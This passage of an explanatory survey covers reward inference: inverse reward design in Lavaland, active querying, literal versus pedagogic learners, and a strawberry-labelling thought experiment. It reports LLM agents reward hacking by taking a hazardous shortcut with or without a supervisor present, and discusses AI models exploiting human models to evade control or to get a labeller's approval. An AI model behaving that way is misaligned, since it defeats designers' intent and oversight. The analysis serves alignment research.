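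The robot therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting position, the average counts on the training map, and the rewards available from other routes. The training-map average worked best in a preliminary comparison, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training map. They also found that the robot did better if it assumed the worst separately at each step rather than once for the whole route. Their explanation is that any one sampled reward function then needs to capture the danger of only one kind of terrain.

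### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, apart from the target. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava on the test map, and compared it with the share for a robot that maximised the proxy literally.

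In the simplest of the four conditions, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including one for lava that had never lit up in training. In the second, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every square on the training map. On the test map, one sensor gave lava the same reading as grass, and the other gave it the same reading as the target. A robot that takes its proxy reward literally will head for the lava if that reward relies on the sensor that confuses lava with the target. Inverse reward design treats a reward that relies on the other sensor as equally likely, so the cautious planner prefers the square that both sensors identify as the target.

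The other two conditions had no lava indicator. For each square, the robot observed 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. In one condition, the simulated designer fitted a linear rule to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains, aiming to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, a classifier sorted each square into one of those three types, and the reward depended on the type.

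The robot that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot, both with terrain indicators and with two sensors, and the results from raw observations were similar. Neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava, but reward functions that happened to penalise the readings lava produced were as likely as the one the designer wrote, and that was enough to make the planner avoid lava.

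Every method did considerably worse with the classifier. A classifier whose only categories are dirt, grass and target has to label lava as one of the three, and there is a good chance that it labels at least one lava square "target". That label removes most of the evidence that the square is unusual before the robot reasons about the designer, and the method can only be cautious about differences that are still present in its input.

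These results should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner by comparing several on the first two conditions, which favours the method in those conditions. The proxy reward functions also didn't come from real designers. The program drew them at random in the first two conditions, and the experimenters set them in the others. The experiments show that the inference and the planner work when the assumption about the designer holds, but they don't show how often it holds for real designers.

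### What the robot has to get right about the designer

One limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list is that their method searches only among rewards that are weighted sums of features, so it can't find the true reward if no such sum comes close. They give the example of a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a weighted sum that penalises red lava and green grass will also penalise a yellow target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that such linear rewards remain a common simplification because they are easier to infer and explain.

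The model of the designer's mistakes is also simple, allowing for random lapses but not for a consistent bias. If Alice had seen lava on the training map and mistaken it for red gravel, the robot would have been wrong but just as confident as in the calculation above. The method protects against cases the designer never considered, but offers little protection against those she misjudged.

This caution also makes the robot avoid squares that could be valuable. A weight of +10 was as likely as −10, so the unfamiliar square might have been a second pot of gold, but a robot planning for the worst case would still have avoided it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot could best use its uncertainty by asking the designer more questions.

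### Asking the designer again

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to inverse reward design, gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice adjusts the program's reward function until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because none of her attempts picked one. Inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight is the best of the batch, not how she would rank the others.

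Their program instead offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks her to choose the best. The only difference between two of them might be whether the program would buy an $8 daytime flight or a $6 overnight one. She wants neither, but by choosing the daytime flight she shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. The program picks the set it expects to reveal the most about the true reward, and after each answer it updates its beliefs using the same model of the designer.

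In tests with simulated designers, as few as five questions about small sets of reward functions led to better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design did, even when the program picked the sets at random. Picking the sets deliberately improved the results further. But Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method can't learn the weight of something absent from the training environment, such as lava. Without lava there, the reward functions Alice chooses between can't produce different behaviour towards it.

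The robot therefore has to change the environment as well as the question, as He and Dragan (2021) proposed in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. Their program searches for the environment in which the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty, and she then writes a reward that works there. They tested it with fourteen robotics experts from their own institution, who each went through several rounds of designing rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The resulting cars broke fewer of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, than cars designed when the program proposed environments at random or chose the most crowded ones.

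Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, two other vehicles on a fairly empty road were enough to make the car crash. In others the car narrowly avoided a collision, so an automatic check for broken rules would have missed the problem. However, the program can only propose environments from a set that someone has supplied, so it can show Alice a lava field she would never have thought of testing only if the set includes lava.

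### A separate reward for each environment

A designer who tests on several maps normally has to find one reward function that works on all of them, and fixing the behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each map. The robot treats each one as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

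$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

A robot can't infer how much weight to give gravel from a reward written for a map without any. The designer can provide that information by writing another reward for a map that has gravel, so they never have to consider everything at once.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people setting up a robot arm to move around a vase, a table and a person. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average. It also reduced regret on new maps by 69.8 per cent, where regret is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. It largely disappeared when every map had all five, because the designer then had to weigh all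 five each time.

The study also provides evidence from real people, which Lavaland lacks. On the grid maps, treating even a single, jointly designed reward as evidence led to lower regret than following it literally. The robot planned using average reward in these comparisons, so the improvement came from the inference, not from caution. But the participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, which the experimenters had generated from a hidden reward function. They only had to express a known goal in numbers, so they had little opportunity to overlook something they cared about.

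Multiplying likelihoods works only if the sources are compatible. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a booking assistant whose owner says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. Either the assistant's model of how her statements reflect what she wants or its model of how her purchases do must be wrong. Every candidate reward is then very unlikely under at least one of the models, so multiplying the likelihoods can give a meaningless answer.

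Their alternative is to fall back on a broader range of rewards that includes compromises between the two. Suppose the flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours. The $9 flight is best if she cares nine times as much about an hour as about a dollar, the $1 flight if the reverse is true, and the $2 flight if she cares equally about both. An assistant that keeps all these possibilities open has a reason to ask before it books, but a broader range gives it less guidance about what to do in the meantime. The method also relies on the sources disagreeing, so if both share a mistake, the assistant may not detect it.

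A theoretical result suggests that very capable systems would need to keep asking what their designers want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a reward function fixed in advance. They prove that the function must contain at least a certain amount of information about the designer's wishes to keep results above a safety threshold. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list because most will turn out to be unattainable. In their example of an agent that maintains software, it could be millions or billions of terabytes.

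The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, which still seems too pessimistic for human preferences. Where the result applies, inference alone does not avoid it, because a robot that infers many possible rewards from one proxy and then plans on their average is still maximising a single fixed reward function. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, or letting it update its reward as it acts, partly by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of.

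### Parts of the idea in language models

Researchers have since applied parts of this approach to language models, most directly the work on asking questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes agents that ask the user to clarify only when the answer should reduce their uncertainty about the user's goal and help them use their tools. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask such questions and rewards it for informative ones. As in the tests by Mindermann and colleagues, the user is simulated and has access to the true intent, so it can always give a sound answer.

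*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) starts from a flawed proxy instead of a vague request. A language model receives a scoring rubric that looks reasonable but contains a loophole, and is likely to write an answer that exploits it. The paper proposes correcting the rubric at the time of use. This approach shares the premise of inverse reward design.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Lavaland. Çağatan and Zhao converted a set of small grid environments, some with lava, into text and gave them to four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Several environments have an observed reward and a hidden one that reflects what the designer wanted. In one, a shortcut leads through a hazardous area and a supervisor is sometimes absent. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.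 GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one, each with a maximum of about 40.

Misunderstanding the task only partly explained the models' failures. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models could often work out the task from the layout and recognised lava tiles as lava. On a boat-racing map, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, well short of the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told. When they trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened.

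Some of the lava failures came from more ordinary mistakes. In one run after the lava had moved, GPT-5-mini recognised it but misjudged its own position and walked into it. These models are also well behind the best of late 2026. The study doesn't test inverse reward design either, because the prompts left out both the reward function and the situations its designer had tried. Without that information, the models couldn't infer which situations the designer had overlooked.

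The planning half of the approach has a counterpart in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with it. Engineers sometimes train several reward models and give less credit to answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing this follow from one formula:

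$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\tau}\bigr]$$

The expectation runs over the possible rewards *r* for an answer, and τ sets how much the planner relies on its own probabilities. The formula gives the average when τ is very large and the worst case as τ approaches zero. In the lava example, the straight route is worth 14.3 when τ is 50 and 9.8 when τ is 5, while the detour is worth 13 either way. So the robot crosses the lava when τ is 50 and takes the detour when τ is 5. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to another common rule, the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

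Hahami and colleagues offer theory and no new experiments, and they stress that such a rule works only as well as its estimate of uncertainty. In inverse reward design, the uncertainty comes from knowing which situations the designer considered. With several reward models, it comes from the differences between them, and earlier work they cite found that such models can fail in the same way. If the models all learned from raters with the same blind spot, they may agree on a bad answer, and even the most cautious planner would then have no disagreement to act on.

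## What happens when the learner's model of the teacher is wrong

A learner's model of its teacher can be wrong, as it was for the preschoolers who assumed that the one squeak they were shown was all there was to learn. A robot watching a person may not even know whether she is teaching. A *literal learner* assumes that she is simply doing the task, while a *pedagogic learner* assumes that she is choosing her behaviour in order to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption does less damage when it is false.

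### A walk on the pavement

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. Two routes are equally good, one across the grass and one along the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes each route half the time, but a person who wants to teach always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both people keep to the pavement.

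Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot believes the person would do this with probability 1/2 if grass is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden, so it now gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/3. The pedagogic robot believes a teacher would never take the pavement if grass were allowed, so it gives the same hypothesis a probability of 0.

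Either robot can be wrong about whether the person is teaching. If she is teaching, her walk on the pavement means that grass is forbidden, and the literal robot is only less sure of this than it could be. A second walk on the pavement would lower its estimate of the probability that grass is allowed to 1/5. If she is not teaching and grass is allowed, there is a 1 in 2 chance that she takes the pavement anyway, which leaves the pedagogic robot wrongly certain that grass is forbidden. No later walk can correct this error, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero.

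To compare all four pairings, suppose the human and the robot share a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the robot gives to the truth.

| Human | Robot | Average penalty if grass is allowed | Penalty if grass is forbidden | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| Just walking | Literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Just walking | Pedagogic | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

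The robot's model of the human is wrong in two of these pairings, and the mistake hurts the pedagogic robot's performance more than four times as much as the literal robot's.

### Why the order is always the same

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings rank in this order in any *common-payoff game*, a game in which all players receive the same payoff. They treat learning from a person as such a game, where only the human knows the objective. The human gives a demonstration, and the robot then either acts on what it has learned or reports its best guess of the objective. Both receive the resulting score.

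Write *H*₀ for the human who simply does the task and *R*₀ for the literal robot, which responds to her. *H*₁ is the human who teaches with *R*₀ in mind, and *R*₁ is the pedagogic robot, which responds to *H*₁. Let *U*₁₀ be the payoff when *H*₁ is paired with *R*₀, with the human's number first, and label the other pairs in the same way. Then

$$U_{11}\;\ge\;U_{10}\;\ge\;U_{00}\;\ge\;U_{01}$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

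- *R*₁ is the best response to *H*₁, so no other robot, including *R*₀, does better with her.
- *H*₁ does at least as well with *R*₀ as *H*₀ does, because that is what it means for her teaching to be an improvement.
- *R*₀ is the best response to *H*₀, so *R*₁ can't do better with her.

The argument makes a strong assumption about the robot, which must make the best possible use of a correct model of the human it expects. It assumes much less about the human, who can be irrational in any way as long as her attempt to teach doesn't make matters worse. Even this weaker assumption can fail. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) notes that people do not teach like idealised Bayesian agents, and that learners often discover cycles of behaviour that earn unlimited reward without completing the task. In such a case, trying to teach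 a literal learner could leave both the person and the learner worse off.

The ranking also doesn't account for how common each kind of person is. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average penalty if more than 60 per cent of people are teaching. So a designer who knows that most users will teach may still prefer the pedagogic robot, even though it does worse with those who don't.

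The assumption that matters most for alignment is the shared payoff: each robot in the ranking has the same goal as the human and can fail only by misunderstanding her. If a robot had other aims, a better model of the human might help it evade her control, and the proof would no longer apply. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes how her worries have shifted toward this problem as language models have improved. She used to fear that a robot told to clean a room would demolish a house of cards because it didn't know that people care about such things. Language models now have this knowledge, but she worries that a model could have it while developers lack a reliable way to make it part of the goal the model pursues.

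### Sixty people on a grid

Milli and Dragan tested whether the ranking holds for real people, using data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty online workers moved around small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and stepping on a given colour either was safe or lost the worker 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The workers knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point.

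Some participants earned points only for their own route. The experimenters told the others that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Participants with this incentive to teach visited several safe colours more often than those without it, and some walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

Both robots watched these routes and guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The literal robot assumed that people were more likely to make a move the more points it would lead to. The pedagogic robot assumed that people also valued teaching, and modelled this by adding a bonus to the reward at each step:

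$$r' = r + \kappa\,\bigl(b_{t+1}(r)-b_t(r)\bigr)$$

Here *b*ₜ(*r*) is the literal robot's belief in the true reward function at step *t*, so a move earns a bonus if it strengthens that belief. κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan used the values that best matched people's routes in earlier research.

The pedagogic robot was least accurate with people who were not trying to teach. As the theory predicts, it did significantly worse with them than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, contrary to the theory, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot's correct assumption that these people were trying to teach therefore gave it no measurable advantage.

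The problem was the pedagogic robot's model of the teacher. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed that model exactly, the pedagogic robot outperformed the literal one. They suspected that some people who were asked to teach behaved literally at least part of the time, which would hurt the pedagogic robot more. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach.

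They then simulated a population in which 70 per cent of people taught as the model predicts and the rest behaved literally. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In another simulation, each person switched between teaching and simply doing the task from move to move. The pedagogic robot was right 97 per cent of the time when everyone taught on half their moves, but only 90 per cent of the time when that share varied between people as it seemed to in the data.

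A mixture of teachers and non-teachers explains only part of the result, because an accuracy of 90 per cent would still have beaten the literal robot. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to deviations from the model they could not identify, and consider these a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot. Their evidence for this is indirect, because it is the gap their simulations left unexplained. It also comes from one kind of puzzle and one model of teaching, and a better model might have changed the result.

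### Why a better predictor can be a worse guide

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more realistic model, in which people switch between teaching and doing the task. The robot's guesses about the reward did not improve, even though this model predicted people's moves far better than either pure model.

Their explanation is that predicting behaviour from a goal and inferring the goal from behaviour are different tasks. If person *i* has the goal *g*ᵢ and does *a*ᵢ, and the robot has the model *q* and the prior *P*, then the two measures of success are

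$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}=\prod_i q(a_i\mid g_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{infer}}=\prod_i \frac{P(g_i)\,q(a_i\mid g_i)}{\sum_{g} P(g)\,q(a_i\mid g)}$$

The left-hand formula is the probability the model assigns to people's actions, given their goals. The right-hand formula is the probability that a robot using the model would assign to people's true goals after seeing those actions.

Milli and Dragan show with nine data points that one measure can rise while the other falls. For example, suppose people with goal A or goal B can take a left, middle or right path. The table shows how often people took each path and the probability that each of two models assigns to it. The models agree about goal A.

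| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A: people who took this path | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal A: both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B: people who took this path | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Goal B: accurate model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B: skewed model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine choices a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times the skewed model's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

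For inferring goals, only the middle path matters, since everyone on the left had goal A and everyone on the right had goal B. If the robot considers the goals equally likely beforehand, the accurate model leaves it undecided about anyone in the middle. It gives the three people there a probability of 1/2 each for their true goals, which makes 1/8, or 0.125. The skewed model gives goal B a probability of 2/3, which is correct for two of the three. Its result is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result, but only three of the nine people took the middle path.)

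The skewed model scores higher here because its error compensates for another one. Six of the nine people had goal B, so the robot was wrong to consider the goals equally likely. If it had started with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of goal B, the accurate model would have scored 4/27 (about 0.148) and the skewed model 16/125 (0.128). But even with a correct prior, a model can become better at predicting behaviour without becoming better at inferring goals. For example, it can capture habits that are the same whatever people want, such as how often they pause.

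Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model to maximise the right-hand formula directly, but note that this is harder because its denominator runs over every possible goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a related approach, which is to collect examples of behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and train a system to infer the reward directly from behaviour. This avoids the need for an explicit model of how people choose or teach, but it still relies on people behaving much the same way on the training tasks as they do later, when the reward is unknown.

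### How much a small mistake can cost

No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a pessimistic result for the worst case and a more hopeful one under an extra assumption. In both cases, the robot picks the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely under its model of the human.

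In the worst case, a robot's model of the human can be arbitrarily close to correct and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. They construct a human who behaves as the robot's model predicts except at the actions in the data. If the differences are narrow enough, the model is still accurate overall, but the robot learns only from those actions, so the differences can completely change which reward it infers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the human would have to deviate from the model at exactly the points the robot happens to see.

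The hopeful result assumes that people's choices respond to rewards in a regular way, known as strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward, where θ̃ is the robot's estimate and θ\* is the truth. On the right, π\* is what the human does and π̃ is what the robot's model predicts. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over the situations *s* the human encounters. The constant *c* is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. Halving the average divergence halves the upper bound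 on the squared error.

The theorem limits the error, and a more accurate model lowers that limit. The actual error can still rise as the model improves, provided it stays below the new limit, so the theorem is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example. The theorem also assumes that the data are enough to single out one reward, so it would not cover the case where lava never appeared on a designer's training map.

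Hong and colleagues recorded ten people steering a spacecraft towards a landing pad in a video game, and the robot had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The experimenters trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually changed the robot's model of them from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The robot's estimates improved as its model did. However, every step moved the model closer to the players' real behaviour, and a researcher trying to improve a model of people usually doesn't know which changes will do that.

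Results were similar for simulated players who had false beliefs about the physics, preferred quick rewards or had too little practice. Dragan (2023), in *Optimized Misalignment*, cautiously concluded that better models of people will probably lead to better inferred rewards. She said the regularity the theorem needs "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small reward nearby because she can't see a large one further off. A robot that thinks she can see both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one. A robot that knew how far ahead she looks would not draw that conclusion.

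Robots can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to assess the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this learns that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst one for her true reward among the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot becomes more confident that she wants the opposite. Some mistakes do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options a person had may be able to choose the safer assumption.

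Misjudging how consistently a person pursues her goals is often a milder error. If she acts more randomly than the learner expects, her behavior is the same as if she acted as expected but had a weaker version of the same reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the expert's resulting shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the shortfall to a quarter.

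More data can also correct some errors. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone choose repeatedly among several options and learn which ones give the best rewards. If the observer is wrong about what that person believed at the start, its errors are largest early on and generally shrink as it sees more choices. A wrong assumption about how the person's beliefs lead to choices also causes errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of people's mistakes assumed that behaviour stays fixed over time, which isn't true of someone still learning the task.

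### Learning how a person teaches

Instead of committing to one assumption, a robot could try to work out how each person teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed this a month before Milli and Dragan's paper appeared. In one of their examples, a person points to a screw she considers short, and a robot has to sort the rest into short and long. She may have picked any short screw, or she may have deliberately picked the longest one to show where the boundary lies. The robot keeps a joint belief about the boundary θ and her teaching style φ:

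$$b^{t+1}(\theta,\phi)\;\propto\;b^{t}(\theta,\phi)\;\pi(u^t\mid x^t,\theta,\phi)$$

Here π is the probability that a person with that boundary and style would take the action *u* in situation *x*. Each time she points to a screw, the robot learns something about both her boundary and her style.

The same approach would help the pedagogic robot in the pavement example. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that the person is teaching. After she takes the pavement, it gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/5 instead of 0. If she crosses the grass the next day, it can conclude that grass is allowed and that she wasn't teaching.

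In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, a robot that learned the style made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one. It eventually did as well as a robot that knew the style from the start, even when it began with a wrong estimate of how common each style was. It also did better than the robots it was compared with on a grid where simulated users favoured squares with high or low rewards to different degrees. But those other robots all assumed an extreme bias towards high or low rewards. The comparison didn't include a robot that assumed an unbiased user, which would have been the closest equivalent to a literal robot.

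Losey and O'Malley simulated all their users, and they acknowledge that a real person's style may not be among those the robot considers. Their robot coped well with users who sometimes moved at random, a style it did not consider. Real people were a harder case in Milli and Dragan's data, where the robot did no better with them when it allowed for a mixture of teaching and plain task behaviour.

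Other evidence favours a learner that expects to be taught. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) found that when an artificial teacher chose examples to teach and the learner allowed for this, the pair reached full accuracy twice as fast as a pair that did neither. This supports the top of the ranking, where the learner's assumption is true. Yuan and colleagues' success with human teachers is a stronger challenge to Milli and Dragan's result. But those teachers only picked from a short list of arrows that the learner could also see, while Milli and Dragan's participants could take any route and so had many more ways to depart from the learner's model of them.

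Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan. They argue that even if a pedagogic robot's model is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over it. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

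Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot begins with only a 1 in 5 belief that she does. She places her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have done this half the time, so its belief in the wide shape rises only to 1 in 3. It puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and put its block at the side. She gets the tall shape wherever she puts her block, whenever the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is below 1 in 3.

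A pedagogic robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to signal this by putting her block on top, so it takes a block at the side as a sure sign of the wide shape and adds another next to it. A person who knows the convention can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to get the best possible result in any task where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The proof assumes perfectly rational partners. They tested the method on the block task, but not with people.

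Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds for these blocks. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced one loses a point. If one person in five wants the wide shape, a pedagogic robot averages 2 points with people who use the convention and 1.2 with people who don't. The literal robot averages 1.6 with both because it always builds the tall shape, so people who want the wide one never get it. The pedagogic robot builds the right shape for everyone who knows the convention, but it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape and don't know that the order of the blocks means anything. It scores higher on average than the literal robot once more than half of its users know the convention.

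## Learning a concept or learning what makes the labeller say yes

Milli and Dragan's robots could misread a person, but they always shared her goal. Yudkowsky's strawberry machine may gain a very good understanding of the person who labels its examples, but then pursue whatever she accepts instead of sharing her goal.

In the full version of the thought experiment, an AI has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. Two people train it. A picker sets strawberries and other objects on the pedestal, and a labeller presses a button when she sees something there that looks like a strawberry. Each press marks a positive example. After training, the AI itself can put objects on the pedestal.

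### From the farm to the button

The labeller's button press is the last event in a chain. A farm grows a strawberry, the picker carries it to the pedestal, and the labeller sees it, judges that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The picker and the labeller want to teach the AI about the strawberry on the pedestal. But all these events ordinarily happen together, so the AI could form its concept around any of them.

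Unusual cases distinguish learning a concept from learning what makes the labeller say yes. Suppose the training data include a strawberry from somebody's garden, a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, and a real strawberry in plain view that she mistakes for a tomato because she is tired. Suppose she then slips on a banana peel, an accident from Yudkowsky's account, and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal.

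| Concept the AI might learn | Labels it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Something from a strawberry farm | garden strawberry, plastic strawberry, "tomato", scarf |
| A strawberry on the pedestal | plastic strawberry, "tomato", scarf |
| Something that looks like a strawberry from her chair | "tomato", scarf |
| Something she judges to be a strawberry | scarf |
| Whatever gets the button pressed | none |

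A concept further along the chain fits better because it already contains the effects of everything before it. Being a strawberry affects the label by affecting what the labeller sees, so "looks like a strawberry from her chair" loses nothing that "strawberry" could contribute. The reverse isn't true, since no fact about strawberries accounts for a banana peel. If each event influences the button only through the next event, a standard result in information theory puts the concepts in order:

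$$H(B\mid S)\;\ge\;H(B\mid V)\;\ge\;H(B\mid J)\;\ge\;H(B\mid B)=0$$

*H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. *S* is whether a strawberry is on the pedestal, *V* is how the scene looks to the labeller, *J* is her judgement, and *B* is whether the button goes down.

The inequality compares the events themselves, but the AI can't observe the labeller's judgement directly and has to infer it from what it knows about people. If it knows a lot about fruit and little about people, the plain concept "strawberry" may predict the labels best. Yudkowsky therefore worries that the problem could stay hidden during development and appear only once the AI is capable enough to understand the labeller.

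### What five wrong labels are worth

A model of the labeller fits the labels better than the concept "strawberry" does, but it is more complicated. Both fit and complexity can be measured in bits. Suppose the labeller gets 5 of 1,000 labels wrong.

A learner that settles on "strawberry" and treats the errors as random noise expects each label to be right with probability 0.995. Recording an event of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so each right label costs about 0.007 bits and each wrong one about 7.6. The total is

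$$995\times 0.0072\;+\;5\times 7.64\;\approx\;45\text{ bits}$$

A rival hypothesis that predicts all five errors needs no extra bits to encode the labels, but it needs *K* extra bits to describe the labeller. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, Bayes' rule puts the odds of the rival over "strawberry" at about 2 to the power 45 − *K*. The rival is therefore more probable when *K* is below about 45. At 30 bits it is favoured by more than 40,000 to 1, while at 60 bits "strawberry" is favoured by about 25,000 to 1.

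With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, encoding the errors as noise takes about 454 bits. A labeller model that takes 60 bits to describe gives a shorter total description after about 1,300 labels, and one that takes 1,000 bits does so after about 22,000. The labeller model stays the same length as the data grows, but the bits it saves increase, so a preference for simple concepts only delays the switch to modelling the labeller.

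How much extra information a learner needs to model the labeller depends on what it already knows. A learner with no notion of people would have to describe human eyesight from scratch, while one that can already predict people only has to specify whose judgement decides the label. Language models are closer to the second case because they learn from text that people wrote.

The errors also have shorter explanations that don't mention the labeller. If all five involve plastic strawberries, "strawberries, real or plastic" explains them in perhaps 20 bits. That is the wrong concept, but it gives the AI no reason to press the button itself. This kind of explanation gets longer with every new kind of mistake, though, while one model of the labeller's eyesight can cover wax fruit, painted stones and photographs together. If each kind adds 20 bits and the model of her eyesight takes 100, the model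 is shorter from the sixth kind onwards.

### Whether the errors are predictable

If the labeller's errors are random, no model of her can predict them, and the 45 bits are unavoidable. If the errors are partly predictable, the learner can save some of those bits. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 objects are shiny, and she misjudges five of those and nothing else. A learner that knows this still needs about 16 bits to record which five, so it saves about 29.

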